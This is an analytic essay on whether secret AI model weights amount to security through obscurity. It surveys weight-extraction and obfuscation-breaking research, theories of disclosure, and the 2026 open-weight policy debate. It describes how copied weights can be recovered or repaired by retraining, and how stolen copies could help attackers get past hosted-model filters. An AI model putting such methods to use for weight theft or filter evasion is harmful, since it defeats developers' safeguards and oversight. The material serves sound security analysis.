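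The most obvious difference between a key and a model's weights is size. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, some 31 billion times as much. A key is small enough to keep in a tamper-resistant chip that does the encrypting and never releases it, but a large model's weights have to be in the working memory of every cluster of machines that serves customers. The larger size also helps the owner, because a terabyte takes longer to move out of the building than a key, which fits in a text message.

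Weights are also much less random than a key. *ZipServ* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory language models take up, examined models that store each weight in 16 bits. Eight of those bits hold the exponent, which gives the weight's rough magnitude. The exponent can take 256 values, but the three most common account for more than two-thirds of all weights, so its eight bits carry only about 2.6 or 2.7 bits of information. In theory, each weight could be stored in about 10.6 bits without losing anything. A good key can't be compressed this way because it is random and has no pattern to exploit.

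Nobody could guess a trillion weights, even at 10.6 bits each, but the number of possibilities is a poor guide to their security, as it was for the simple substitution cipher. Many different sets of weights do the same job. In some common kinds of network, doubling the weights leading into a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) and halving those leading out gives exactly the same outputs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* allows for this by subtracting 64 bits from the length of the "key" for every neuron.

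A rival can match a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same recipe produce different weights, and Carlini and colleagues pointed out that expense is what protects a model from imitation. The imitator has to collect the data, train many trial versions to find good settings, and then pay for the final run. A rival with enough money and skill can do all of this without seeing the original. Weights differ from a key in this respect, because spending money on making new keys won't open someone else's safe unless one of them happens to fit.

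Weights are least like a key when it comes to replacement. Changing a lock makes a stolen key useless, but training new weights is expensive and doesn't stop the stolen ones from working, because they never depended on the developer's servers. Replacing a cipher key doesn't undo all the harm either, since an enemy who recorded old messages can still read them, but the old key can't decrypt messages sent under the new one. Anyone with the hardware to run a stolen model can keep using it on new questions, although it will lose commercial value as better models appear.

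The remaining difference is how much ordinary use reveals. A good cipher can encrypt an enormous number of messages without exposing its key, because its designers made that their main aim. Carlini and Athalye's 2019 guide describes a secret that fails this requirement, a fixed random number added to every output of a network. An attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract that estimate from the actual output to find the secret. A network's designers aim for accuracy, and its answers are useful only because they depend on the weights. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be deeply surprising if networks withstood attacks that their designers had never considered. In under an hour, they recovered a network of 100,000 weights almost exactly from its outputs. A trillion-weight model is ten million times larger, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but nobody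 has designed such a model to hide its weights in use.

### Nearly correct keys and nearly correct weights

Suppose an attacker guesses a 256-bit key and gets 255 of the bits right. With a modern cipher, the decrypted message is still gibberish that looks no different from the result of a wild guess. An attacker who knew that only one bit was wrong could try all 256 corrections, but the gibberish doesn't show that the guess was close. Designers intend this, because if a better guess produced a slightly more readable message, an attacker could change one bit at a time, keep every change that helped, and have the whole key after a few hundred attempts.

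Developers find a model's weights through training, which improves them a little at a time. This works only because slightly better weights give slightly better predictions. The same property makes weights poor keys, because a key that is almost right should be useless.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a language model with 1.5 billion weights to about a sixteenth of its size, replacing every weight with a crude approximation. They then retrained it on roughly 0.01 per cent as much text as its developer had used. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, fell by 1.6 per cent. Random weights that went through the same retraining scored no better than chance, so the ability must have survived in the approximate weights. Quality declined smoothly as the team compressed models further, and there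 was no point at which losing one more bit made a working model useless.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) reports a similar result for weights that an attacker recovered only approximately. After at most six minutes of fine-tuning, the copied model predicted ordinary text about as well as the original.

An older experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022) wanted to let an untrusted server run a model without learning its weights. A server can calculate with encrypted numbers, but multiplying two of them takes almost 19 times as long as multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. The team therefore asked whether an owner could encrypt only some of the weights and reveal the rest. They trained a small network to sort colour photographs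 into ten categories, hid a share of its weights, and had a simulated attacker fill the gaps with zeros, averages or random numbers.

The complete network was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With a random tenth of the weights hidden, the attacker's version was right about 58 per cent of the time. When the owner hid the largest weights, the attacker's best result over ten runs was about 44 per cent. Once the owner hid more than a fifth, the remaining weights gave the attacker hardly any advantage. A simpler network for reading handwritten digits lost accuracy much more gradually.

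These figures depend on an assumption stated by Rizomiliotis and colleagues, that the attacker had a little data for checking the result but not enough for retraining. Such an attacker can fill in the missing weights but can't correct them by retraining. Most real attackers would have some data to retrain with, and the experiments with rough copies show how much a little retraining can repair. The figures therefore may not show that a fifth of the weights can serve as a key to the rest.

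Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, tested attackers who could retrain the model. They studied models that run on the customer's own phone or computer. These devices may have a secure area that the owner can't inspect, but it is too small and slow to run a whole language model. Developers have therefore proposed doing the light work there and sending the heavy multiplications to an ordinary graphics chip, with the weights disguised. Disguises include shuffling the weights, rescaling them, or adding numbers that the secure area later subtracts.

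The team tried five published disguises and a combination of them on one image model and three language models. An attacker who used the disguised weights unchanged got about 40 per cent of answers right on average, which is what guessing would score on the same tasks. By this measure the disguises worked as well as encryption. But they left much of the weights' underlying pattern intact. An attacker who used that pattern and retrained on no more than 1 per cent of the original task data got about 90 per cent right, compared with 91 per cent for the full model.

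The attackers did have a head start, because each secret model was a fine-tuned version of a public one. They would have scored 62.5 per cent by fine-tuning the public model on the same data and ignoring the disguised weights. A developer that trained a model from scratch and never released a relative of it would give attackers less to work with. The largest model in the study also had only about 1.5 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues devised a stronger disguise that reduced the attackers' average score to about 62.5 per cent, but they tested it only against their existing attack and did not claim that it was secure in general.

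The scheme in *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts selected parts of a model and keeps the restoration keys in secure hardware. Its designers aim for practical resistance to known recovery methods and explicitly do not guarantee that recovery is cryptographically impossible. Schemes like this use short secret keys kept separate from the weights, and engineers wouldn't need to add them if the weights were good keys themselves.

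### Weights as the design

The argument for calling weights a design is that a language model consists of little else. Its code is short and much like the code of other models. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to keep customers' prompts private, describes the structure of a modern model's operations as largely standardised and often public, and the learned weights as holding the provider's core property. Two models with identical code can differ completely in which chemistry questions they can answer, which requests they refuse and how they respond to flattery, because all of that is in the weights. On this view, a developer that publishes the code but withholds the weights is keeping the essential part of the design secret.

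*Gaming security by obscurity*, a 2011 paper by the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic, offers a vocabulary that supports this view. It describes codebreaking as a game in which each player has a type and some secrets. A poker player's type includes their habits and appetite for risk, and their secrets are the cards they hold. In these terms, Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system means that the type is public and only the secrets are hidden. Pavlovic wrote, "The key is the secret, the lock is the type." Since a player's type determines how they behave, weights appear to belong to the type. They fix how the model responds to every customer and, unlike a hand of cards, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

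Researchers who test machine-learning systems also often treat weights as part of the known system. The 2019 guide cites Kerckhoffs as the reason to test an image classifier claimed to resist doctored pictures against an attacker with complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. *SpanKey* (2026) describes a scheme that adds a separate secret to a network and assumes that an attacker may already have the weights. The scheme offers no cryptographic guarantee, but it shows that an engineer can assume the weights are known and put the key somewhere else.

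This is strong evidence about how to test a defence, but it doesn't show that the owner should hand over the weights, since the principle does not call for publication. The guide also concerns the promise that a classifier will resist doctored pictures. If that promise holds only while the weights are secret, the defence relies on obscurity. A developer that withholds a language model's weights to stop other people from running it is making a different promise, which it could not keep after giving the weights away.

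Pavlovic also noted a difficulty in separating keys from algorithms. Computers store programs as data, so both are just strings of bits. "Why can I hide a key and cannot hide an algorithm?" he asked. His answer was that the two have to do different things while they are hidden. Encrypted data only have to stay unreadable until someone with the key decrypts them. A program given to other people has to run on their machines and still conceal how it works. This kind of concealment, called obfuscation, is much harder. Pavlovic cited a proof that it is impossible for some programs, because any version that does the same job reveals the original code.

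His example was the DVD. Film companies encrypted their discs to prevent copying, but each disc had to carry its own key or nobody could have played it. The companies could only hide the key and hope that few customers would find it.

Weights are a particularly awkward case of this because they are stored like data and work like a program. Pavlovic's answer suggests asking where they run. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can keep the weights encrypted in storage, decrypt them to run the model, and send customers only the answers, so it never has to give anyone a working program that hides its own contents. A developer that puts the model on a customer's phone is in the film companies' position, and the attacks by Zhou and colleagues show what can happen. The makers of the MIFARE Classic had the same problem because every card they sold contained the secret cipher. Much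 of the support for the rule that secret algorithms eventually come out comes from algorithms that customers could take home and examine. The rule therefore applies less strongly to weights that stay on a developer's servers, although someone may still steal them.

Withholding weights also fits poorly under security through obscurity, which relies on ignorance that a good enough explanation would remove. Once researchers had explained CRYPTO1, anyone with suitable equipment could attack the cards that used it. An equally thorough explanation of how a language model works would not let anyone run it unless the explanation included the weights. A thief can run the file without understanding it, and even the developer cannot fully explain how the numbers produce the answers.

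Calling weights a design makes much more sense for a spam filter. Spammers have little use for a filter of their own, but they would like to study the one that blocks their messages. Carlini and colleagues noted that an attacker who has the full model can easily make inputs that get past this sort of detector. If a company's filter works only while spammers lack its weights, the weights are part of a protective mechanism, and keeping them secret is obscurity in the usual sense.

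### Weights as the thing being guarded

A model's weights are worth stealing in themselves because whoever has them has the model, whereas a codebreaker wants a key only for the messages it decrypts.

Engineers who protect models usually describe weights as property to guard. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents an encrypted file format for distributing language models, whose weights it calls valuable intellectual assets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends encrypting models whenever they move between systems, and changing the keys when a model goes from training into service. A developer who follows this advice has keys that are separate from the weights and can quickly replace them without changing the weights. People also encrypt keys with other keys, so the fact that weights are encrypted doesn't show that they aren't keys themselves. But people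 use a decrypted key to open something else, whereas they can run decrypted weights directly.

Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind and says he wrote solely in his academic role, made a comparison that fits this view. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), he conceded that the measures that make models refuse requests are not foolproof, but said that locking a pistol in a cabinet is still different from leaving it out on a table. But he also called open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own, and accused people on all sides of the debate of serving their own interests.

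His comparison separates the design, the key and the thing being guarded, which are often confused in arguments about obscurity. Gunsmiths know how pistols work, so the owner isn't hiding a design. If someone copies the cabinet key, the owner can change the lock. The pistol is what the cabinet protects. Nobody would call keeping it there security through obscurity unless the cabinet had no proper lock and the owner was hoping that visitors wouldn't think to look inside.

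Weights differ from a pistol in other ways. The police may recover a stolen pistol, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original file in place and can make any number of further copies, so a single security failure can be permanent. A closed model is also less like a pistol in a cabinet than one at a shooting range, where customers can fire it under supervision but can't take it home. Comparing weights to a weapon assumes that they are dangerous. Someone who thinks of a model as more like an encyclopedia could accept that weights are the thing being guarded and still object to guarding them.

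A more technical objection is that weights do unlock other things. Carlini and colleagues mentioned that people with full access to a model have reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition network and extracted sensitive text, potentially including credit-card numbers, from language models. An attacker can also practise on a stolen copy before attacking the hosted version. The leaked faces and text are simply more content, like the home address in a patient's file, so they do not make the weights a key. The second objection is better, because if practising on a stolen copy lets an attacker get past the hosted service's safeguards, then the secrecy of the weights was protecting something besides the weights.

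### A developer that withholds only the weights

A developer could publish the full architecture of its model, including the number and size of the layers, along with its training method and the design of its safeguards. Anyone could then read how it trained the model to refuse requests, what its filters block and which patterns its monitoring staff look for. The developer would keep the weights secret, along with its passwords and encryption keys.

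Publishing the architecture and method has a commercial cost because a rival can skip many of the trial runs, though it still has to find the data and pay for the final run. How much secrecy about the architecture would have protected is less clear. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) calls an architecture a highly valuable asset that outsiders usually can't get, which is in tension with the view that most architectures are standard. It also points out that if an attacker can copy a network's behaviour without knowing the architecture, hiding the architecture is not a promising protection. In 2023, Amit Daniely and Elad Granot showed that such copying was possible for networks with a single hidden layer.

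If the weights are a key, this developer passes Kerckhoffs's disclosure test, because everything except one named secret is public. But Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change the key at will. The weights are a poor key by that standard, since the developer can't cancel a stolen copy.

If the weights are the design, the developer has published the generic parts and hidden the part that matters. It would then have to build safeguards that still work when an attacker has the weights, even if it never releases them.

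If the weights are guarded content, the principle applies to the security measures that protect them. The developer meets it if it could also publish how its servers check identities, which staff can reach the files and how it encrypts them, and still keep a thief out. The publications in this example don't show whether it could, because they describe the filters and not who can copy the weights. A developer could publish every safeguard of this kind and still rely on security through obscurity by keeping its weights on a poorly protected server whose address it hopes nobody will find, even though the weights themselves are content.

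Imagining a leak helps to decide whether weights are a key, a design or the thing being guarded. A thief who has the weights already has what they wanted, and the developer cannot undo the theft by replacing the weights. Both facts fit the third description and count heavily against calling the weights a key.

The case for calling weights a design depends on whether the hosted service's filters and monitoring still work after a copy of the weights is stolen. If someone who has studied the copy still can't get dangerous help from the service, its safeguards did not depend on secret weights. If they can now get past the filters, the developer was relying on that secrecy, and for this purpose the weights were a hidden design. The answer may differ between developers, and a developer can find out before any theft by giving trusted testers the weights and asking them to break into its service.

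## When hiding a system helps attackers or defenders

A developer that lets trusted testers study its safeguards hopes they will find flaws before an attacker does. Publishing the safeguards would bring in many more testers, but attackers would read the same material. People who say "no security through obscurity" assume that publication helps defenders more than attackers, and for a long time they based this mainly on experience. Since 2002, a few researchers have tried to work out when the assumption is true.

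### Why openness might make no difference

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

His argument starts from the order in which testers find bugs. They will probably find a bug that appears once every ten minutes almost at once, and one that appears every 42 minutes a little later. After a million hours of testing, most of the remaining bugs take more than a million hours to appear, so reliability improves slowly. Engineers had long known that a large system will run for 100,000 hours between failures only after at least that many hours of testing.

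Suppose that bug i has a small chance E_i of showing up in any one test. The chance that it survives t tests is about e^(−E_i t), and the chance that the next test sets off one of the surviving bugs is

E = Σ E_i e^(−E_i t) ≈ K/t.

Obvious bugs add little to this sum because testers have already removed them, and very obscure ones add little because they rarely appear. Most failures come from bugs in between, with E_i close to 1/t. If bugs are spread evenly across scales, with roughly as many that take ten to a hundred hours to appear as take a hundred to a thousand, the sum is about K/t, so doubling the amount of testing halves the failure rate. The constant K is lower for code that was better to begin with.

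Now suppose the owner hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and only the attacker lacks it, the attacker's chance of success per test falls to K/λt. But if the testers lacked it too, their t tests did only as much good as t/λ tests with the code. The attacker's chance is then

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t,

which is what it would have been if everyone had the code.

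For example, let K be 1 and λ be 4, which is within the range of 3 to 5 that Anderson later cited for mature systems. If testers spend 10,000 hours with the code, an attacker who also has the code will then need about 10,000 hours to find a bug. Hiding the code from the attacker alone raises that to 40,000. If the owner hides it from the testers as well, they remove only the bugs that 2,500 hours with the code would have revealed. An attacker with the code could then find a bug in 2,500 hours, and one without it would need four times as long, or 10,000 hours again.

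The tie depends on outsiders doing most of the testing, because a company's own staff can always see its code. If only the staff ever test a system, hiding the code mainly slows attackers, and secrecy helps. Anderson argued that outsiders do most of the testing of a large commercial product. Dozens of salaried testers work with the code, but tens of thousands of customers then try the product without it. Even if λ were 100, the customers' effort would soon outweigh the testers'.

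### What breaks the tie

In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson compared his result with a theorem about auctions to answer some readers who thought he was claiming that open systems are never better than closed ones. Under the theorem's conditions, a seller makes the same money on average from any well-behaved type of auction. Real bidders don't meet those conditions, so governments that sold radio spectrum to phone companies under slightly different rules raised very different amounts. The theorem is still useful to an auction designer because it identifies which conditions to check.

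Anderson's own conditions were that a system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Many companies do not meet the last condition. According to a study he cited, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a manufacturer nine months' warning before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all that time arguing about which department was to blame. He thought companies might fix little without the threat of publication.

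Openness may also lead programmers to write better code, since they take more care when strangers will read it. Anderson tried to support this by comparing Windows with the open-source system GNU/Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so if only the amount of testing mattered, it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. But both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. He inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. The inference is shaky, because reported vulnerabilities are a rough measure of reliability, and Anderson himself said that Windows attracted more hostile attention.

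Other departures from the ideal favour secrecy. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search open code for places where it works, while someone attacking a closed system has to build tests first. Volunteers also tend to fix the failures that annoy them, so they are unlikely to give the smartcard software in Linux as much attention as an enemy government might. Anderson compared the defenders to a Wild West sheriff who has to guard every bank, while the bandits need only one.

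He thought the number of bugs mattered more. If a system has a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, so the chance of having removed the one the attacker found is only one in a thousand. Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, concluded that publishing and repairing flaws in such a system might do more harm than good, because the repaired copies would be barely safer and anyone could break into the unrepaired ones.

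That conclusion depends on the flaws being independent, but some are related. Banks protect customers' PINs with special processors. For about twenty years, the design of these processors was fairly obscure, and few people outside the payment industry looked at them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Related flaws can also favour defenders, because programmers who understand one can build tools that catch the rest.

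Anderson did not estimate which of these effects was largest. He wanted data, ideally from a program that had split into open and closed versions, to compare how their reliability grew.

### Attackers who can try again

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from a disagreement between professions. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous American slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships". Swire asks how much disclosure helps attackers and, as a separate quantity, how much it helps defenders.

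If disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, the owner of the information should publish it, as open-source programmers do. If it helps attackers a lot and defenders little, the owner should keep it secret, as armies do. Sometimes disclosure helps both a lot, as when the FBI considers sharing a lead with the CIA, and the owner must weigh the gain against the risk of a leak. Disclosing information that is already public makes little difference to either side.

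How much attackers gain from a disclosure depends largely on how easily they could have learned the same thing by trial and error. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), illustrates this with a pit dug in a path and covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but anyone who survives will avoid the pit next time and can tell others where it is. The householder can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, much as a cipher's user changes keys. A hidden camera stays useful longer because a trespasser can walk past it many times without noticing it.

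Attackers can easily test firewalls, mass-market programs and ciphers thousands of times and tell each other the results, whereas an attack on a military base is expensive and may happen only once. For this reason, Swire concluded that secrecy usually protects a computer system less than it protects a base. He thought secrecy helped most in surveillance, where attackers learn least from each attempt.

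The weak point in Swire's model is the estimate of how much attackers learn. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought this was harder to estimate than Swire had allowed, and warned that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions, such as assuming that an attack will take weeks to prepare. Swire agreed that it was often hard. Because he ranked the quantities in his model only as high or low, people can use it to organise an argument about a particular secret, but not to settle a close case.

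How much defenders gain from publishing a weakness depends on who they are. An army knows its soldiers, can tell them about a weakness privately and can order them to fix it. The maker of a popular program can't identify or command its users, and often can't warn them without warning attackers too. Publication helps the software maker more, because it may be the only way to reach the people who need to act.

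*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), objected that Swire had slightly missed the point of the slogan against security through obscurity, which is to choose carefully what secrets to rely on. Armies hide a troopship's route because they cannot encrypt a ship as they would a message. On this view, soldiers and cryptographers mostly agree, but cryptographers have better secrets to choose from. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, had already accepted the cryptographers' rule for ciphers and was asking how far it applies beyond them.

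### Where flaw-hunters choose to look

Anderson's formula takes the amount of testing as given. But people who hunt for flaws choose their targets, and hiding a system may change who looks at it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, modeled that choice as a game to test Bellovin and Bush's claim that attackers can learn of hidden flaws long before most defenders do.

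The players are hunters who look for flaws. Good hunters report flaws so that someone can fix them, while bad hunters exploit or sell them. Bad hunters generally earn more, since ransomware gangs can extort millions while an honest researcher may get a modest bounty and some professional credit. The simplest version has two hunters and two systems. The systems are identical except that the open one costs nothing to examine and the closed one costs k. Openness here includes published code, good documentation, a promise not to sue researchers, and payment for reports, all of which make a system cheaper to examine.

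Each hunter picks one system or stays at home. If n hunters examine the same system, hunter i finds the flaw first with probability

p_i = w(s_i) / [w(s_1) + w(s_2) + ... + w(s_n)],

where s_i is the hunter's skill and w is a function that gives more weight to greater skill. Two equally skilled hunters have a half chance each, three have a third each, and a hunter who works alone is certain to win. If the flaw is worth V to the hunter, the expected return is V × p_i on the open system and V × p_i − k on the closed one. Park and Park gave both kinds of hunter the same range of skills, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the rewards. They then looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no hunter could do better by switching alone.

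Suppose a good hunter and a bad hunter are equally skilled. A flaw is worth 20 to the good hunter and 100 to the bad one. The open system is free to examine, and the closed system costs 30. The good hunter would lose at least 10 by examining the closed system, so they examine the open one. The bad hunter would make 50, half of 100, by sharing the open system, but makes 100 − 30 = 70 by examining the closed system alone. Each hunter therefore has a system to themselves and is certain to find a flaw. The good hunter reports the flaw in the open system, and the bad hunter exploits the one in the closed system.

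If the cost rises to 60, the closed system would bring the bad hunter only 40, which is less than 50, so both hunters examine the open system and nobody examines the closed one. Hiding the system has worked, because the bad hunter never finds its flaw but finds the open system's flaw half the time. Park and Park's theorem for two hunters excludes this case by requiring that a flaw's value to a bad hunter be at least twice the cost. A prize of 100 meets that condition at a cost of 30 but not at 60.

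Suppose the cost stays at 60 but there is a second bad hunter. Each of the three people on the open system then has a one-third chance, so a bad hunter's return falls to about 33. Either bad hunter can do better by moving to the closed system, where the return is 40. Once one has moved, the other has no reason to follow, because only the good hunter is left to share the open system.

| Hunters | Cost of the closed system | Bad hunter's return if everyone stays on the open system | Return from moving alone to the closed one | Who finds the closed system's flaw |
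|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good, one bad | 30 | 50 | 70 | The bad hunter |
| One good, one bad | 60 | 50 | 40 | Nobody |
| One good, two bad | 60 | 33 | 40 | A bad hunter |

Park and Park call the two forces congestion and selection. Congestion means that each hunter's chances fall as more people examine the same system, which pushes some hunters towards the closed one. Selection means that only hunters who expect a large reward will accept the harder search there, and most of those hunters are bad. Anderson's tie between open and closed systems does not allow for selection, because he assumed that a harder search slows everyone equally without changing who takes part.

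### How many hunters it takes

The example needed a third hunter because selection does harm only if somebody examines the closed system. Even three may be too few, since the example assumes that the two bad hunters can settle which of them will move. If each has to choose without knowing what the other will do, then in the equilibrium where they behave alike, each picks the closed system only 10 per cent of the time, and nobody examines it about 81 per cent of the time.

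Park and Park therefore analyzed a version with many hunters, who differ in skill and motivation and do not know how many rivals they have. Bad hunters tend to be more strongly motivated, but some good hunters are more motivated than some bad ones. Each hunter pays to examine the closed system only if their motivation is above a cutoff that depends on their skill. If someone finds a flaw in each system, the closed system's finder is more likely to be bad than the open system's finder. If there are enough hunters, and very strong motivation is more common among bad hunters than among good ones, the closed system is also more likely than the open one to have its flaw found first by a bad hunter, even after counting the chance that nobody finds it.

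The number of hunters required can be quite small, because the chance that nobody examines a system falls quickly as the average number of people examining it rises. With an average of five, that chance is less than 0.7 per cent. Park and Park calculated how many hunters would be enough in 54 combinations of effort, skill and motivation, assuming that a fifth of all hunters were bad. When bad hunters were on average twice as motivated as good ones, between 6 and 28 were enough. When the two kinds were almost equally motivated, skills varied widely and the closed system took a lot of effort to examine, the number needed rose to 4,303. These are cautious upper limits, and the true requirement is probably lower in many cases. A popular operating system easily has that many people looking for flaws, but an obscure factory controller may not.

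The result for very large numbers of hunters may depend on the assumption that open systems cost nothing to examine. If everyone has to pay even a small amount, then as the number of hunters grows, only the most motivated examine anything, and the mix of good and bad hunters becomes the same everywhere. Park and Park think the result would still hold for realistic numbers, and they show that it holds if even a small fraction of good hunters can look for free, for instance because they come across flaws by accident.

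They also assumed that the closed system costs good and bad hunters the same, but an owner can change that. In the earlier case of one good and one bad hunter at a cost of 60, if the owner lets the good hunter in for free, the good hunter goes to the closed system, where it can have the whole prize of 20 instead of half of it on the open one. The bad hunter stays on the open system, which no longer has a good hunter looking at it. This doesn't contradict Park and Park, who count invitations and bounties as forms of openness, but it does show that an owner can get the benefit of outside scrutiny without publishing the system.

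All of this is theory, and Park and Park knew of no earlier rigorous analysis, theoretical or empirical, of the arguments against obscurity. Evidence is hard to collect, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if its owner had opened it. Park and Park's proof makes the profession's view more credible by showing that it follows from plausible incentives, but it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is for a particular system.

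### Servers, filters and weights

Park and Park's conclusion applies to an AI company only if three assumptions hold. The harm has to come from a flaw, something the owner would remove if they knew about it. Someone who finds the flaw has to be able to get it fixed. And the system must not itself be the means of harm, so that a perfect copy in an enemy's hands would do no damage.

The second assumption is becoming less reliable even for ordinary software. Hoepman and Jacobs cited evidence that developers release repairs for open-source programs almost twice as fast as for closed ones, but they excluded embedded devices, whose software is often hard to update. Park and Park report that AI tools now find flaws faster than human developers can check and repair them, leaving a growing backlog. Their model leaves out what happens after a discovery, but they suggest that the backlog would strengthen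 their result by discouraging good hunters, who want to see flaws fixed. They may be right about who finds a flaw first, but a good hunter's discovery also protects fewer people if nobody acts on it.

All three assumptions hold fairly well for the servers on which a laboratory stores and runs its models. A thief breaks in through some mistake in the software or its settings, the laboratory can correct the mistake once it knows, and a login system is harmless in itself. Much of the software is used elsewhere, so many good bug hunters already have reason to examine it. But by Swire's reasoning, publishing a map of one company's network would bring little benefit, because few outsiders could use it for anything except an attack and the company can order its own staff to make repairs. Repairs protect the weights only if the laboratory makes them before a theft.

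A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a hosted model also fails through flaws, such as not recognising a reworded request. The laboratory can install a better filter for every customer at once. But a repair may not make the filter much harder to get past, because people may keep finding gaps, as in Anderson's system with a million bugs. A copy of the filter would do no direct harm, though an attacker could practise on it. Customers can already probe the hosted version by sending requests, so a secret filter is more like the pit than the camera unless the laboratory notices the probing and bans them.

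The assumptions fit weights worst when the worry is that someone will use the model to do harm. A person who gets help with a biological weapon from a downloaded model is using a real ability of the model, and there may be no bug for a well-intentioned researcher to report. The model's willingness to help could be called a flaw, but the developer can't make people who already have the weights install a fix. Barry Fitzgerald, a free-software advocate whose criticism Swire reproduced in his 2004 response, pointed out that governments keep the designs of Trident missiles secret to stop enemies from building their own, and that reason for secrecy would remain however many friendly engineers checked the designs.

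Weights can also have flaws in the ordinary sense. A model may write insecure code, repeat private data from its training, or contain a hidden trigger that someone planted. These flaws hurt the people who rely on the model, and outside researchers who have the weights can look for them more thoroughly than customers who see only the model's answers. Park and Park's argument applies to that search if users install the repairs. If a model has no seriously dangerous abilities, the third assumption also holds, and the case for letting everyone examine its weights is about as strong as it is for other software.

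## The argument that withholding weights is obscurity

People who call secret weights security through obscurity usually do so in a sentence or two and leave the reasoning to the reader. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers of closed models rely on secrecy to keep those models safe.
2. Decades of experience in computer security have discredited reliance on secrecy.
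3. Weights are the kind of thing that this experience covers.
4. When a system is open, more people find its flaws, and somebody fixes them.
5. Withholding weights therefore makes models less safe.

The first three claims would show only that secrecy is weak protection. A developer could accept them all, add stronger safeguards and still keep its weights secret, because weak protection does no harm by itself. The conclusion follows only if secrecy also does harm. The fourth claim is that it does, because too few people can look for flaws in a closed model, so the flaws remain.

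### Who has made the argument

The best-known version of this argument is in the open letter of 24 July 2026, which Microsoft published and more than 200 organisations signed. The signatories wrote that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. They gave little argument for extending the claim from software to models.

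Its conclusion is also milder than the one above. The signatories warned against relying solely on closed models and asked policymakers not to restrict open ones prematurely, but they didn't ask any company to publish its weights. Google and OpenAI both signed, although they offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Presumably neither company thinks that withholding weights makes its own products less safe.

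Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, had argued in April against "proprietary obscurity", its term for keeping a system's code inaccessible (*AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). Companies often ship programs as machine code that people find very hard to read, but AI tools are getting better at working out what such code does. Much of the old software inside devices exists only in this form, and nobody maintains it anymore. Owners who relied on the code being unreadable are therefore losing that protection.

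That is a good argument about software, but it doesn't extend to weights on a developer's server. The attacker in Hugging Face's example already has the program and needs help understanding it, whereas the customer of a hosted model has no file to analyze, however good the tools become.

Park and Park apply the phrase to models more directly. They remark in their introduction that AI companies "have adopted similar narratives to justify model secrecy", citing Hall and colleagues. Their theorem about good and bad flaw-hunters assumes that somebody can fix the flaws the good ones report. In August, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) stated the argument more fully. It holds that anyone can scrutinise an open system, whereas only a closed model's own developers examine its inner workings.

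The argument is older than the 2026 dispute. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public about the risks and benefits of releasing weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* records 332 responses. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) urged the government to learn from earlier debates about encryption and leave open models unrestricted. Withers (2024) was more cautious, writing in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software, with important distinctions.

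NTIA recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. Security Boulevard's *Why NTIA Support of Open-Source AI is Good for Security*, a commentary for software professionals, praised the agency for avoiding "security through obscurity". The commentary defined this as hiding the inner workings of software to prevent misuse, and argued that hiding a generative model is no more reliable than hiding ordinary software.

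### What closed developers rely on

Closed developers do rely on keeping their weights private, and some say so. In Anthropic's 27 July 2026 reply to the letter, Dario Amodei wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agrees, noting in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model.

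The first claim is true if "secrecy" means that outsiders don't have the file. But passwords are secret in the same sense, and the objection to obscurity is to relying on outsiders not knowing how something works.

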